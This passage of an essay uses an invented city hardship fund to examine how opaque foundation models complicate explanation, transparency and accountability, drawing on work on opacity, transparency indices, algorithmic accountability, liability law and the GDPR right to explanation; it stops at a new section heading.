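# Uninterpretable Foundation Models: Accountability, Human Connection and the Choice of a System

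## What makes a foundation model uninterpretable, and to whom

A foundation model is an artificial intelligence model that is trained on broad data and that people can adapt to many tasks. The large language models behind chatbots are the most familiar kind. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) coined the term in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a report from Stanford University. They chose the word "foundation" because such a model is unfinished. Other organisations build their own applications on it, and any flaw in the model can pass into all of those applications.

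Foundation models often outperform simpler systems, but they are opaque, meaning that nobody can follow how they get from input to output well enough to check it. That is awkward for any organisation that makes decisions about people. Applicants it turns down may want to know why, and someone has to answer for the decision. Some applicants would also rather have dealt with a person.

Foundation models are opaque because developers train them instead of writing their rules by hand. A training program has the model predict the next word, over and over, in an enormous quantity of text, and adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters) until the predictions improve. GPT-3, the OpenAI language model that Bommasani and colleagues used as their main example, has 175 billion parameters. Its developers trained it only to predict words, but it turned out to be able to do simple sums and write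 short, mostly working computer programs.

### A hardship fund and its scorecard

An invented city runs a hardship fund that gives one-off grants to residents who can't pay for rent, heating or food. The fund receives 10,000 applications a year. Caseworkers can talk to applicants and fill in a points scorecard, which has five lines, and five points earn a grant. The city can instead buy a system, built on a foundation model, that reads the whole file (the form, the bank statements, the landlord's letters and the applicant's own account) and recommends a grant or a refusal.

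| Circumstance | Points |
|---|---|
| Two months or more behind with the rent | 3 |
| Heating or electricity cut off | 3 |
| Child under five in the home | 2 |
| Lost a job in the last 90 days | 2 |
| Savings above one month's rent | −4 |

Suppose an applicant is two months behind with the rent and lost her job 95 days before she applied. She has no young children and no savings, and her heating still works. She scores three, so the city refuses her. The whole reason for the refusal is in the table. If she can show that her last day at work was a week later than the date on the form, the gap shrinks to 88 days, she gains two points, and the city approves her application.

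Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how a model produces its outputs, and the scorecard is highly interpretable. The computer scientist Zachary Lipton proposed a test, which the philosopher Creel discusses in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*. A model passes if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation behind the prediction. Anyone can do this with five lines of addition, but no one can with 175 billion parameters. But Mann, Crook and colleagues (2023) point out in *Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems* that even a decision tree, a branching series of questions, becomes hard to follow once it has enough branches. A scorecard with 400 lines would also be hard to follow.

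Creel's further objection to Lipton's test is that someone can follow one input through to its output without understanding the system. A program may have one easy path, such as the one that prints an error message, and many others that nobody can follow. So when a vendor walks the city through one simple case, that shows little about the other 9,999.

When a model is too complicated to read, people usually turn to a post-hoc explanation, an account of the output that a separate method, or the model itself, produces afterwards. The well-known method LIME queries the opaque model from the outside and fits a simple linear formula to its behaviour around one case. For a refused applicant it might yield "rent arrears counted in favour, recent bank deposits counted against". This looks like a scorecard, but the formula is a second model that imitates the first one locally, and the first model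 never used it. The formula may not be faithful, meaning that it may not report what actually produced the output. Bommasani and colleagues warn that an unfaithful explanation can do harm by persuading people to trust a bad model more than they otherwise would.

### What it does, why it did that, and how it works

Bommasani and colleagues distinguish three questions about understanding a model: what it does, why it gave a particular output, and how it works inside.

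One can find out what a model does by testing it. The city could run 500 old applications through the system and see whom it would have refused. This is the easiest kind of knowledge for an outsider to get, because it requires no access to the model's parameters. It is still hard to get, because a foundation model has no fixed list of tasks and small changes in wording can change its behaviour. For example, GPT-3's accuracy at judging whether a film review was favourable changed with the half-finished sentence that followed the review. In one version it had to complete a remark about what "she" felt, and in another a remark about what "I" felt, although a human reader would see these as more or less the same request.

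Asking why the model gave an output means looking for causes in the data, either parts of this file or training examples that moved the recommendation. LIME is an attempt to do this. Asking how the model produced the output also requires understanding its mechanism. A researcher could test GPT-3 to establish that it added two small numbers correctly, and could perhaps show that the two numbers in the prompt affected the answer. Neither finding would show whether the model performs something like addition internally or relies on a pattern that only correlates with it.

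The distinction matters for the hardship fund because a model might estimate an applicant's race from the letters in her name, and the estimate might affect its recommendation. Bommasani and colleagues use this mechanism as an example and argue that evidence of it could support a duty not to use a model in loan applications or policing. Tests of what the model does might miss the mechanism if the estimate mattered only for unusual combinations of inputs. Someone would have to know how the model works to rule it out with any confidence. The methods available in 2021 captured only a small part of a model's internal workings, and researchers have made progress since but still cannot explain them fully.

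Foundation models pose a complication of their own, which Bommasani and colleagues call their "one model-many model" nature. GPT-3, for example, can translate French and do arithmetic. It may use a common set of mechanisms for both, in which case a researcher who identifies those mechanisms has learned something about every task. Or it may be closer to a collection of separate specialized models stored together, in which case an explanation of its arithmetic may be useless for explaining its French. Nobody knew where foundation models lay between these extremes, and Bommasani and colleagues thought the answer would be central to understanding them.

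Generalising from an explanation of one output is much less safe for a foundation model than for an older, single-task network, even between inputs that look alike. It was already a little risky for the older networks. If an explanation method showed that horizontal strokes mattered when a network read one handwritten 7, people were tempted to conclude that the network looked for horizontal strokes in all 7s. Even if the city's vendor has good evidence about how its model handles insurance claims, that evidence may be no guide to how the model handles hardship applications. Evidence about rent cases may not carry over to heating cases either. The city would need to test explanations on its own files.

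### Secrecy, lack of expertise, and complexity

So far "opaque" has meant too complicated to follow, but people also use the word for at least two other situations. Jenna Burrell's 2016 paper on machine learning is the standard source for distinguishing all three. Someone may be hiding how the system works. The system may be open to inspection, but understanding it takes training that the person asking doesn't have. Or it may be so complex that training doesn't help, because it calculates over far more dimensions than people can reason about.

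These causes of uninterpretability should be kept separate because they have different remedies. If a developer publishes all of its model's parameters, they are no longer secret. But the city's caseworkers still can't read those billions of numbers, and no consultant can use them to explain why someone was refused.

Technical expertise alone does not make a model interpretable either. Creel describes physicists at the Large Hadron Collider who considered using deep learning to decide which particle collisions to keep, since they save only about 100 of the 600 million that occur each second. They were highly trained and working on their own experiment, but they could not have reconstructed why the algorithm kept one collision and discarded another. Some of them called the prospect "a nightmare". A machine-learning specialist hired by a city would be in the same position, and could not examine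 the model at all if the vendor's contract kept it confidential.

A simpler system can still be opaque to the people it affects. The city could replace the foundation model with the five-line scorecard but keep the scorecard secret so that applicants can't tailor their answers. Mann and colleagues list preventing people from gaming a system among the ordinary motives for concealment. The woman with three points would then know as little as before. Or the city could publish the scorecard in official language that she lacks the expertise to understand.

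Mann and colleagues extend Burrell's list to eight sources of opacity, including lost knowledge (companies still run software in COBOL, a 1950s language whose last generation of programmers is retiring) and representations foreign to human thought, where a network responds to patterns that mean nothing to a person. They suggest checking first whether somebody is concealing the system and, if not, whether the relevant experts can understand it. If the experts can, everyone else needs better tools, teaching or advice, and the system's complexity becomes the problem to work on only if they can't. They offer this order as a starting point that practitioners have yet to validate, but it's sensible for a city because asking a vendor for documents is far cheaper than commissioning research.

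The question "is this model opaque?" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies to whom. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, treats opacity as a relation between a person and a system, and describes three grades of it. In shallow opacity, the affected person doesn't know how the system reached its output, but the institution knows or could find out. A bank that tells a customer only that "the system has decided" may simply be unwilling to explain. In standard opacity, the experts don't know either, and in deep opacity, they could not possibly know. The applicant may not be able to tell which of these she faces, because the refusal letter looks the same in each case.

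Müller also points out that people who ask why a credit card company turned them down want a justification, in terms of reasons, rather than a causal story. If the city could give our applicant a perfect record of every multiplication the model carried out on her file, she would know exactly what caused her refusal but not whether it was fair. Somebody would have to translate the mechanism into reasons, and somebody else would have to judge whether those reasons were good.

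### Knowing the algorithm, the code and the run

Experts can also understand one aspect of a system and not another. Creel sets aside opacity caused by secrecy or lack of training and distinguishes three kinds of transparency. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules that turn inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened when the program ran on one occasion, with particular hardware and data.

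Each can be present without the others. Cosmologists on the Dark Energy Survey knew what function they wanted to compute and implemented it with two standard software packages. When they compared the results, they found coding errors that their field had not noticed, which showed that they understood the algorithm but understood the code less well than they had thought. In balloon-borne telescopes, cosmic rays strike the electronics and flip individual bits of data. Neither the algorithm nor the code causes these errors, so reading the program will not reveal them.

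Foundation models are deep neural networks. Engineers know the learning algorithm of such a network because they wrote it, and in a small network they can even trace each artificial neuron's response to a given input. But they don't know the learned algorithm, the rule (if there is one) by which those responses add up to a classification. In Creel's terms, the network lacks functional transparency, which is the kind that matters most to a refused applicant.

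The run also matters, and the city can log which version of the model handled a file, what instructions the model received, and which documents went in. If the scanner dropped the second page of a landlord's letter, the log will show this. A mistake like this could easily cause a bad refusal, and finding it requires no progress in interpretability.

### What developers disclose

In the everyday policy sense, transparency means disclosing a system's data, design, tests and use. The fullest measure of it for foundation models is an annual index, and *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports the third edition. The researchers wrote 100 yes-or-no indicators, of which 34 concern what goes into a model (data, labour, computing power), 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern its use and effects. They contacted 23 companies and scored 13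 on their flagship models as of May 2025. Seven companies filed their own reports. For the other six, including Anthropic and DeepSeek, the researchers gathered public information with help from an AI agent. Two people scored every indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time, and the companies could then contest the result.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's web page, reports an average transparency score of about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney tied for the lowest at 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba scored in between, with an average of 36. Companies were most secretive about training data, computing power and what happens once people start using the model. Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, earned no points for basic information about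 the model, such as its size and architecture.

The average had been 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. Wan and colleagues made the test harder and kept only nine of the 100 indicators unchanged, so the drop from 58 to 41 isn't entirely due to companies disclosing less. Some of it is, though. AI21 Labs, for instance, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. Only 30% of the companies that the team approached agreed to submit reports, compared with 74% the year before.

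Now suppose the city buys from IBM, which scored nearly perfectly. The city would know a great deal about where the training data came from, how IBM tested the model and who may use it. It would not know why the model recommended refusing our applicant, because none of the 100 indicators concerns why a model produced a given output. The closest one covers whether users can see the intermediate text that some models write before answering, which may or may not be a faithful account of how the model reached its answer. Publishing a model's weights (its learned parameters) doesn't provide that explanation either. Alibaba and DeepSeek both publish theirs, and Stanford CRFM gave them 26 and 32. A city should ask for disclosure because it remedies secrecy, but disclosure doesn't make the model any less complex.

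Current transparency practices also seem to suit some people better than others. Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, surveyed 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build it and 56 who work on policy. Of the builders, 53% said that current practices reflect their needs very well, compared with 49% of the policy group and 28% of users. The policy figure is less certain because the group was small and recruited largely through friends of friends. The survey probably understates the problem for the hardship fund, because the users surveyed had all chosen to use an AI tool, while an applicant whose file passes through one did not choose it and may not know it is there.

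### Two claims from 2021

Two claims by Bommasani and colleagues frame the city's choice. One is that progress in interpretability can backfire. Large models are deployed mostly by powerful companies and institutions, which have a motive to exaggerate each small advance so they can carry on as though the problem were solved. The paper's term for this is "ethics-wash". The other claim is that many interpretability methods need access to a model's parameters, so the people who gain understanding are those who already own the model.

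This argument about incentives is plausible, though Bommasani and colleagues don't document a case of it. For example, a vendor might add a panel to the hardship system that highlights phrases in the applicant's letter. The caseworkers might find it reassuring, and the city might tell its council that the system "explains its decisions", even though nobody outside the vendor could check whether the highlighted phrases affected the outcome. Bommasani and colleagues think that methods open to everyone could move knowledge, and some power, back to the people whom these models evaluate, so they don't conclude that the research should stop. They ask researchers whether a method makes a model interpretable to its owners or to everyone. The city could likewise ask its vendor whether the applicant, or an adviser acting for her, can run the tool too.

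The other claim is that an organisation may reasonably turn down a model that performs better. Even if a foundation model were more efficient and accurate than the current arrangement, a community might prefer "an existing solution that highlights other values such as human connection and interpretability". Bommasani and colleagues base this on respect for persons, a principle from medical research ethics, and treat the refusal as an exercise of autonomy. They also name the distribution of government services as a likely area of special concern, where the law might require proof that a system has certain properties before it is used. The hardship fund falls in that area.

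One could object that caseworkers are opaque too, since no one can read the calculations inside their heads. Müller cites philosophers who see a double standard in asking more of machines than of people. I think the objection has some force when caseworkers decide by instinct.

It is much weaker against caseworkers with a scorecard, because anyone can redo their arithmetic and an applicant can ask them to recheck a date.

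The harder difficulty is that Bommasani and colleagues don't say how much more accurate the model would have to be before it became unreasonable for the city to prefer a system it can interpret. If the model made the right decision in just one more case out of every hundred, it would decide 100 more applications correctly each year, some of them from people who went without heating because of the city's preference.

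## Finding out who would have to answer for a decision

However accurate the model is, some people who should get a grant will be refused one. Before the city decides what extra accuracy is worth, it needs to know who would answer for those refusals and what answering would involve. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, an ombudsman, a council committee or a journalist. Much of the research on algorithms uses this definition. The actor has to explain and justify what it did, the forum can then ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

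An actor is accountable only if it can face consequences, but these needn't be punishments. Ombudsmen in many countries cannot formally sanction anybody, but they can be very good at getting people redress. If no consequence is possible, the actor is only handing out information. A developer that publishes a thousand pages about its model has not accounted for anything yet, because nobody in particular has questioned it and nothing happens if the pages are bad.

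### One wrong refusal, step by step

Suppose the city buys the foundation model and instructs it to apply the scorecard's criteria to the whole file. The woman who was two months behind with her rent still states on her form that she lost her job 95 days before applying, but this time her file also contains a final payslip showing that it was 88 days. She qualifies for a grant. The model recommends a refusal anyway, a caseworker signs it, and she appeals to a panel of councillors.

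With the scorecard, the city could show her the table, and she would see at once that the date was wrong. With the model, the city has only its log of the run and the caseworker's signature. If the log shows that the scanner dropped the payslip, that explains the refusal. If the payslip went in, the city can't tell why she was refused. The model may have given more weight to the date on the form, counted a transfer from her sister as savings, or reacted to something nobody would think of. The caseworker could read the file and write down reasons, but they wouldn't be the reasons for the refusal, and a machine-written explanation may be no truer. Fuller disclosure by the vendor wouldn't help much either. *Algorithmic decision-making based on machine learning from big data* lists the limited gain in answerability among the objections to it.

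Next, the panel asks the caseworker and the vendor about the decision. The caseworker says they relied on the model, and the vendor doesn't know why the model did what it did. The panel can also correct the date on the form and run the file again. If the result is now a grant, the date probably mattered. But the vendor may have replaced the model since, and a language model can give different answers to the same file, so one changed answer proves little. The panel would have to run both the original and the corrected file many times, which most panels of councillors won't do.

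A panel can still judge the outcome, since anyone can read the payslip, count to five points and see that the refusal was wrong. The conduct behind the refusal is harder to judge. A caseworker who misread one payslip made an ordinary slip, while one who disregarded payslips from certain employers did something much worse, and a panel would treat them differently. When a model makes the error, the panel has no such basis for telling whether it was isolated or systematic.

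The city can reverse the decision, apologise and pay. But consequences are also supposed to prevent the same mistake from happening again, and Bovens points out that officials adjust their behaviour because they expect to have to account for it. The city might retrain the caseworker or redesign the form after a human mistake, but nobody knows what to repair when the model makes one.

The school district in Houston, Texas, rated teachers with a program called EVAAS, which estimated from pupils' test results how much each teacher had added to their progress. Teachers could lose their jobs over low scores, but they could not check those scores because SAS, the company behind the program, kept the calculations as a trade secret. Their union sued, and in May 2017 a federal court let its claim about unfair procedure go to trial because teachers with no meaningful way to verify a score could lose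 their jobs by mistake. The scores also depended on one another, so correcting one teacher's score could change other teachers' scores. The district settled later that year and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they couldn't verify.

The same court rejected the argument that using such scores was irrational in itself. So the district could use an imperfect measure, but it was in legal trouble because nobody could check this one. Much of the opacity in Houston came from secrecy, which SAS could have ended by publishing its equations. A city using a foundation model could end up in the same position even if nobody hid anything.

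### Many hands in many companies

So far the forum has at least known whom to question. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to this when computers are involved: many hands, "bugs", the computer as scapegoat, and ownership without liability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-authored, reconsidered the four barriers for machine learning.

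"Many hands" means that so many people contribute to a system that no one person is clearly to blame when it does harm. Ethics Unwrapped's *Therac-25* applies the idea to a radiation-therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The machine had two prominent software errors, a failed microswitch, and fewer safety features than earlier versions. Each person involved could easily think their own part was too small to matter.

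Machine learning adds more people who contribute to a decision. Some choose the data, some define the task, some train dozens of candidate models and pick the one with the best score, and some watch the model once it is in use. Many of them start from a model that another company trained, which has its own long list of contributors. Cooper and colleagues still think that tracing a harm through all these contributions is a solvable technical problem, and they suggest auditing each stage separately instead of waiting to examine the finished system.

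Bovens suggests that forums can get around the problem by holding the organisation itself to account for the collective result, instead of looking for the individual responsible. The alternatives are to hold the person at the top responsible for everything, to hold every member responsible, or to judge each person by their own contribution. Judging individual contributions is the fairest basis for punishment. Our applicant wants a grant and has no wish to punish anyone, so it is enough for her that the city issued the refusal.

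The people involved in a decision may not all work for one organisation. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) describes how software companies used to assemble components into a finished product, whereas now each company often runs its own component and others use it over the internet. For example, one firm's software might turn the scanned letters into text before the city's supplier, a small firm, sends each file to a large developer's model running on a cloud company's servers. If the payslip disappears between the scanner and the recommendation, any of several companies could have lost it. The route can also differ between files, because a handwritten letter might go through an extra service that a typed one doesn't need.

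Cobbe and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which a company in such a chain cannot see. A company generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom they deal with, but not much more. The developer knows how it trained the model but may not know that a city is using it to ration emergency grants. The city knows its applicants but little about how the model was trained or tested. A proper risk assessment needs both kinds of knowledge, so Cobbe and colleagues think that often nobody can make a reliable one. That may be too pessimistic for the hardship fund, since a city can describe its plans to a vendor and refuse to sign until it has seen relevant test results. They also point out that the developer may change the model after the city has finished its assessment, which is a harder problem to solve.

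The instructions have the same problem. A language model's behaviour depends heavily on its system prompt, the standing text that a company puts in front of the user's message. *Position is Power* (2025) found that each company along the chain can add such text but see only its own, so it treats this as an accountability problem too. The city can log all of its own instructions and still not know that its supplier added a line about treating cash deposits with suspicion.

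*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) calls the result "accountability fragmentation" and proposes dividing responsibility according to what each company contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. This is a sensible way to divide responsibility between companies, but it requires somebody to know who contributed what. According to *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), researchers have done relatively little to document the relationships between the organisations in these chains. An applicant who is short of money for heating can't be expected to trace those relationships herself. The city should therefore answer to her for the whole decision and pursue its suppliers separately, under contracts that require them to keep records and hand them over.

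### Blaming the error rate, or the algorithm

Nissenbaum's "bugs" barrier to accountability is the habit of treating software errors as a natural hazard. In 1996 this was often just an excuse. Cooper and colleagues observe that the excuse has since become more plausible, because a statistical model always makes some mistakes, and engineers usually distrust one that scores 100%. They imagine a skin cancer detector that is 94% accurate in testing. If it is also 94% accurate in real clinics, its developers can describe every missed cancer as expected.

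If the fund's model were also right 94% of the time, it would decide 600 applications wrongly each year. The vendor could truthfully tell our applicant that she was one of the 600, but that would not settle whether anyone could have prevented her refusal. People decided that 94% was good enough and how many appeals staff to hire for the other 6%, and they can answer for both decisions.

The computer becomes a scapegoat when people say it did wrong and leave the matter there. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming the bullet for a shooting. Developers who use machine learning have new versions of this excuse. For instance, they usually shuffle their training examples, and Cooper and colleagues cite research in which a different order changed how well a model detected tumours. The developers of a poor version could blame chance, although they tested and released it. Developers can also switch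 between excuses. If a forum won't accept that an error fell within the expected rate, they can call it a bug, and they can switch back if the forum rejects that too.

A hospital can use an algorithm as a scapegoat even if it involves no machine learning. In December 2020 Stanford's medical centre in California drew up a list for its first 5,000 doses of Covid-19 vaccine. Only seven of its more than 1,300 resident physicians were on it, although many residents treated Covid patients. When the residents protested, officials blamed a "very complex algorithm". A few days later *MIT Technology Review* published the algorithm, which was a simple formula that gave staff points for factors such as age and job. Residents scored badly because they were young and, since they rotate between departments, had no fixed location to enter. People had chosen every rule in the formula, which was much more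 like the hardship fund's scorecard than a foundation model.

Officials can claim that a system is opaque when it isn't. At Stanford this excuse lasted only days, because outsiders could read the formula and see that it was simple. If the hospital had used a foundation model, "very complex algorithm" would have been accurate, and journalists could not have refuted it by publishing the parameters.

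Salvaggio (2025), in *The Black Box Myth*, complains that AI companies benefit from this kind of confusion. However complex a large language model is, people choose its training data, write its system prompt and decide how to filter its output, and they could disclose all of this now. For example, he traces the distinctive character of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to a line of ordinary English in its system prompt. Such disclosures wouldn't explain any one refusal, but the councillors on the panel can still ask who wrote the instructions, who picked the test cases and who accepted the error rate, and "the model is a black box" doesn't answer any of those questions.

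### Who ends up with the blame

The remaining barrier, ownership without liability, is contractual. Nissenbaum noticed in the 1990s that software companies claimed strong property rights in their products while denying responsibility for what the products did. Cobbe and colleagues find that providers of AI services have more control than those companies had, because the model stays on the provider's computers. The provider can change or withdraw the model at will, and its standard terms disclaim liability for what happens when customers use it. A large developer with many customers can do without one city, so the city may have little power to negotiate.

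European data protection law can divide responsibility oddly. Providers typically present themselves as processors, who only handle data on the customer's orders, which leaves the customer with most of the legal duties. Yet the customer may be a small organisation that has never examined the inner workings of the system it is supposedly directing. The EU's Court of Justice looks at the facts rather than the contract, but only if someone brings a case.

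Cooper and colleagues describe a variant of the scapegoat barrier in which the company blames the human user, and mention Tesla and the accidents involving its Autopilot feature. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this pattern after studying several famous accidents and their press coverage. The human absorbs the blame and so protects the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, even though she had limited control over what the technology did. An *Observer* column, *Moral crumple zones*, lists people who have been in this position, including the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the Air France pilots and the safety driver in the self-driving Uber that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber and later charged the driver.

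We can't tell from a few notorious accidents how often this happens, but it could easily happen at the hardship fund. Suppose the city saves money by cutting its team to two caseworkers. Each would have to sign about 23 recommendations every working day, or one every 20 minutes. When the panel asks why one of them approved a wrong refusal, "I followed the system" will sound like negligence, but overruling the system is hard too. A caseworker who disagrees with a scorecard can point to the line that is wrong. If she disagrees with the model, she has only her own opinion to set against a recommendation that is usually right. If the city wants her signature to be a real check, it has to give her enough time to read the file and the authority to reject the recommendation. It should also track how often she rejects one, because a reviewer who has agreed 5,000 times in a row may not be reviewing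 the cases at all.

Perhaps nobody deserves the blame for a decision. Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that this will be common with machines that learn. We traditionally hold the maker or operator of a machine responsible for what it does. But if the machine learns, they cannot even in principle predict how it will behave, and Matthias concludes that we can't fairly hold them responsible for it. Society must then either stop using such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge.

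The argument is convincing for some mistakes. If the city tested the model thoroughly and the model then failed in a way nobody had reason to expect, it would be unfair to blame anyone. The argument is much less convincing for our applicant. The city could not have predicted that the model would refuse her in particular, but it knew the model would wrongly refuse somebody, and it can be at fault for running such a system without a decent appeals process. The city could also realistically give up the model, since it already has a scorecard. Even if nobody is to blame, the city can still owe her an answer and a remedy.

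### Can a city be accountable without explanations?

One might press the double-standard objection further, because accountability has never depended on reading anyone's mind. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2019) reviews evidence that human decisions also have many transparency problems. The psychologists whose work Young (2022) describes for the British Psychological Society think that people ask more of algorithms because they wrongly believe they understand how other humans decide. Yet societies regularly hold judges and doctors to account by auditing their procedures, comparing their results and making them or their employers pay for mistakes.

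In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill argues against the case made by Zerilli and colleagues, breaking it into two premises: that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision makers, and that, if so, it is a mistake to worry that such AI should be more transparent. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also defend a double standard for certain kinds of situations.

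For the hardship fund, the second premise looks weaker than the first. Even if a caseworker's brain is as hard to read as a neural network, the panel can call her in, show her the payslip and ask whether she noticed it. Her answer may be mistaken or self-serving, but she was there, other people can contradict her, and she will probably check payslips more carefully afterwards. Her mistakes also stay within her caseload, whereas a flaw in the model can affect all 10,000 files. A city has reason to ask more of a decision maker that it can't question and that handles every case.

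The rest of the objection is stronger. Joshua Kroll and colleagues argued in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017) that an organisation can prove it followed a fair procedure without revealing or explaining its program. Before the fund opens, the city would publish a cryptographic commitment to its model and instructions. Nobody can work out the model or instructions from this short string of characters, but if the city later changes either, they no longer match the string. When our applicant appeals, an auditor can check the model and instructions against the string, run her file and confirm that the city applied the same system to her as to everybody else. With a zero-knowledge proof, the city could show this without letting the auditor see the model.

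This would catch a vendor that swapped models halfway through the year, or an official who rigged the result for a friend. It would not catch a model that overlooks everyone's payslips. To find that, an auditor would have to look at outcomes, for instance by having experienced caseworkers decide a sample of files and comparing their decisions with the model's, which doesn't require understanding the model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends something similar on a larger scale. It calls for outside evaluators to test foundation models, and for a system for reporting the harm that models do after release, because no safety policy will prevent all of it.

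Audits like this are good at finding common errors but often miss rare ones. Suppose the model makes a particular mistake with one application in every 1,000, which is ten people a year. A random sample of 500 files has only about a 39% chance of including one of them. Our applicant could be among those ten, and the audit would probably miss the mistake and pass the system.

Good records help with single cases, up to a point. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) builds on a proposal that organisations should record relevant information throughout the process, starting with the problem the algorithm is supposed to solve. With ordinary software, investigators can use such records to trace a failure to its cause. Kroll (2020), in *Accountability in Computer Systems*, cites the official inquiry into the first Ariane 5 rocket, which veered off course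 and broke up less than a minute after launch in 1996. Investigators traced the failure to a piece of reused code that put a number into a space too small for it. They could find the faulty instruction because somebody had written it, whereas the records of our applicant's case may lead only as far as the model.

A court can make an organisation pay for a result without learning what caused it. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) describes how a German court held Google liable in June 2026 for the AI summaries in its search results. Google argued, among other things, that users could check the answers themselves and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court rejected its defences and called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities". On that reasoning, it doesn't matter how the model came to write them. Air Canada lost a similar case in 2024, after its chatbot promised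 a customer a discount that the airline refused to honour. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but it still had to pay.

These rulings stop defendants from blaming the computer, at least in those courts. They should also change behaviour. Schneier expects that the German ruling, if it holds, could force Google to invest in its system until harmful errors become extremely rare. Cooper and colleagues want strict liability, meaning liability without proof of fault, for a range of harms to which many people contribute. The cost would then fall on whoever is best placed to prevent the harm rather than on the person who suffers it.

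But Google's victims, unlike our applicant, can tell when something has gone wrong. The Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac is suing Google because its AI summary falsely identified him as a sex offender. He knew this was false without needing an explanation of the model. A refusal letter contains no such obvious falsehood. Our applicant may reasonably assume that the fund was short of money or that other people were worse off, and then she won't sue or even appeal.

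She would also have trouble proving her case. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive addresses this problem for products, including software, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. A claimant normally has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused the damage. But a court can find that technical or scientific complexity makes it excessively difficult for her to prove the defect or the causal link, even after the manufacturer has disclosed its evidence. If she then shows that the defect or the link is likely, the court presumes that it exists, and the manufacturer can try to disprove it.

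The Directive deals cleverly with uninterpretable models by shifting more of the risk to the manufacturer if nobody can explain the system, without requiring anybody to explain it. It would rarely help someone in our applicant's position, though, even if the city were in the EU, because it covers death, injury, property damage and data loss, but not purely financial losses such as a missing grant. If her heating stayed off and she became seriously ill, her illness would count as damage under the Directive. She would still have to show that a defect in the software probably played a part, and her claim would ordinarily be against the manufacturer, not the city.

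Compensation and deterrence can therefore still work without interpretability, provided that the law covers the loss and the victim knows she has suffered it. Auditors can also still detect patterns, though they are less good at catching rare errors. A city that cared only about these functions could buy an opaque model in good conscience if it insured itself, kept good records and paid for regular audits.

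An uninterpretable model interferes more with correcting one person's case. The panel can always ignore the model and decide the case afresh, and the city should guarantee every applicant the right to a fresh decision. But somebody first has to suspect a mistake, and the applicant is usually the best person to spot it because she knows her own life. If a scorecard gives her no points for losing her job, she can check the date and find her payslip. If the city can tell her only that the system recommended a refusal, she doesn't know whether to send a payslip, a bank statement or a letter from her sister. The fresh decision may then repeat the old mistake, because the panel is working from the same incomplete file.

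She loses the reason for the refusal entirely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that people often confuse responsibility with liability, and that focusing only on who must pay leaves out answerability, the duty to account for what one did. The city could pay our applicant the full grant, with interest, and still be unable to tell her why it refused her in November or whether it will do so again next winter.

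## Checking what the law requires the organisation to explain

In some places, such as the European Union, our applicant may have a legal right to an explanation, so the city has to work out before it buys the model whether it could give her one. That depends on whether the system makes a decision about her, how large a part it plays, what the city must explain, to whom, and who holds the evidence.

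### A decision about a person, and who really makes it

The main source of the right is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person has explicitly consented, or if a law authorises the decision and contains suitable safeguards. Under Article 15, someone subject to such a decision can require the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use her data, to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved".

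Refusing money to someone who can't pay for heating affects her significantly, though other uses of the same model may not. If the city only uses it to translate applicants' letters, the model makes no decisions about applicants. But if it ranks applications by urgency and the fund runs out every March, a low ranking can amount to a refusal.

The city can't easily use the exceptions. It has no contract with the applicant, and somebody who needs money for heating is hardly free to withhold consent. The city would therefore need a law that authorises automated refusals. The obvious way to avoid needing one is to have a caseworker sign each refusal, so that the decision is no longer "solely" automated.

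That only works if the caseworker really decides. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and the review must be more than a token gesture. A caseworker who signs a recommendation every 20 minutes and almost never disagrees would have trouble showing that her review meets this standard.

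The EU's Court of Justice closed a similar loophole in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay and supplies the scores to lenders. A lender rejected an applicant, who asked SCHUFA about the score and received the number and a general outline of the method, but not the weights. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and that the lender made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision where a third party "draws strongly" on it (quoted by Mondaq). Otherwise the applicant might get no explanation, because the agency, having made no decision, wouldn't owe one and the lender generally wouldn't have the information.

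SCHUFA and the lender were separate companies, so the judgment doesn't settle whether a recommendation counts as a decision when it stays inside one organisation. But the reasoning applies fairly easily to that case too, so the city would be unwise to rely on a signature to show that a person made the decision.

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

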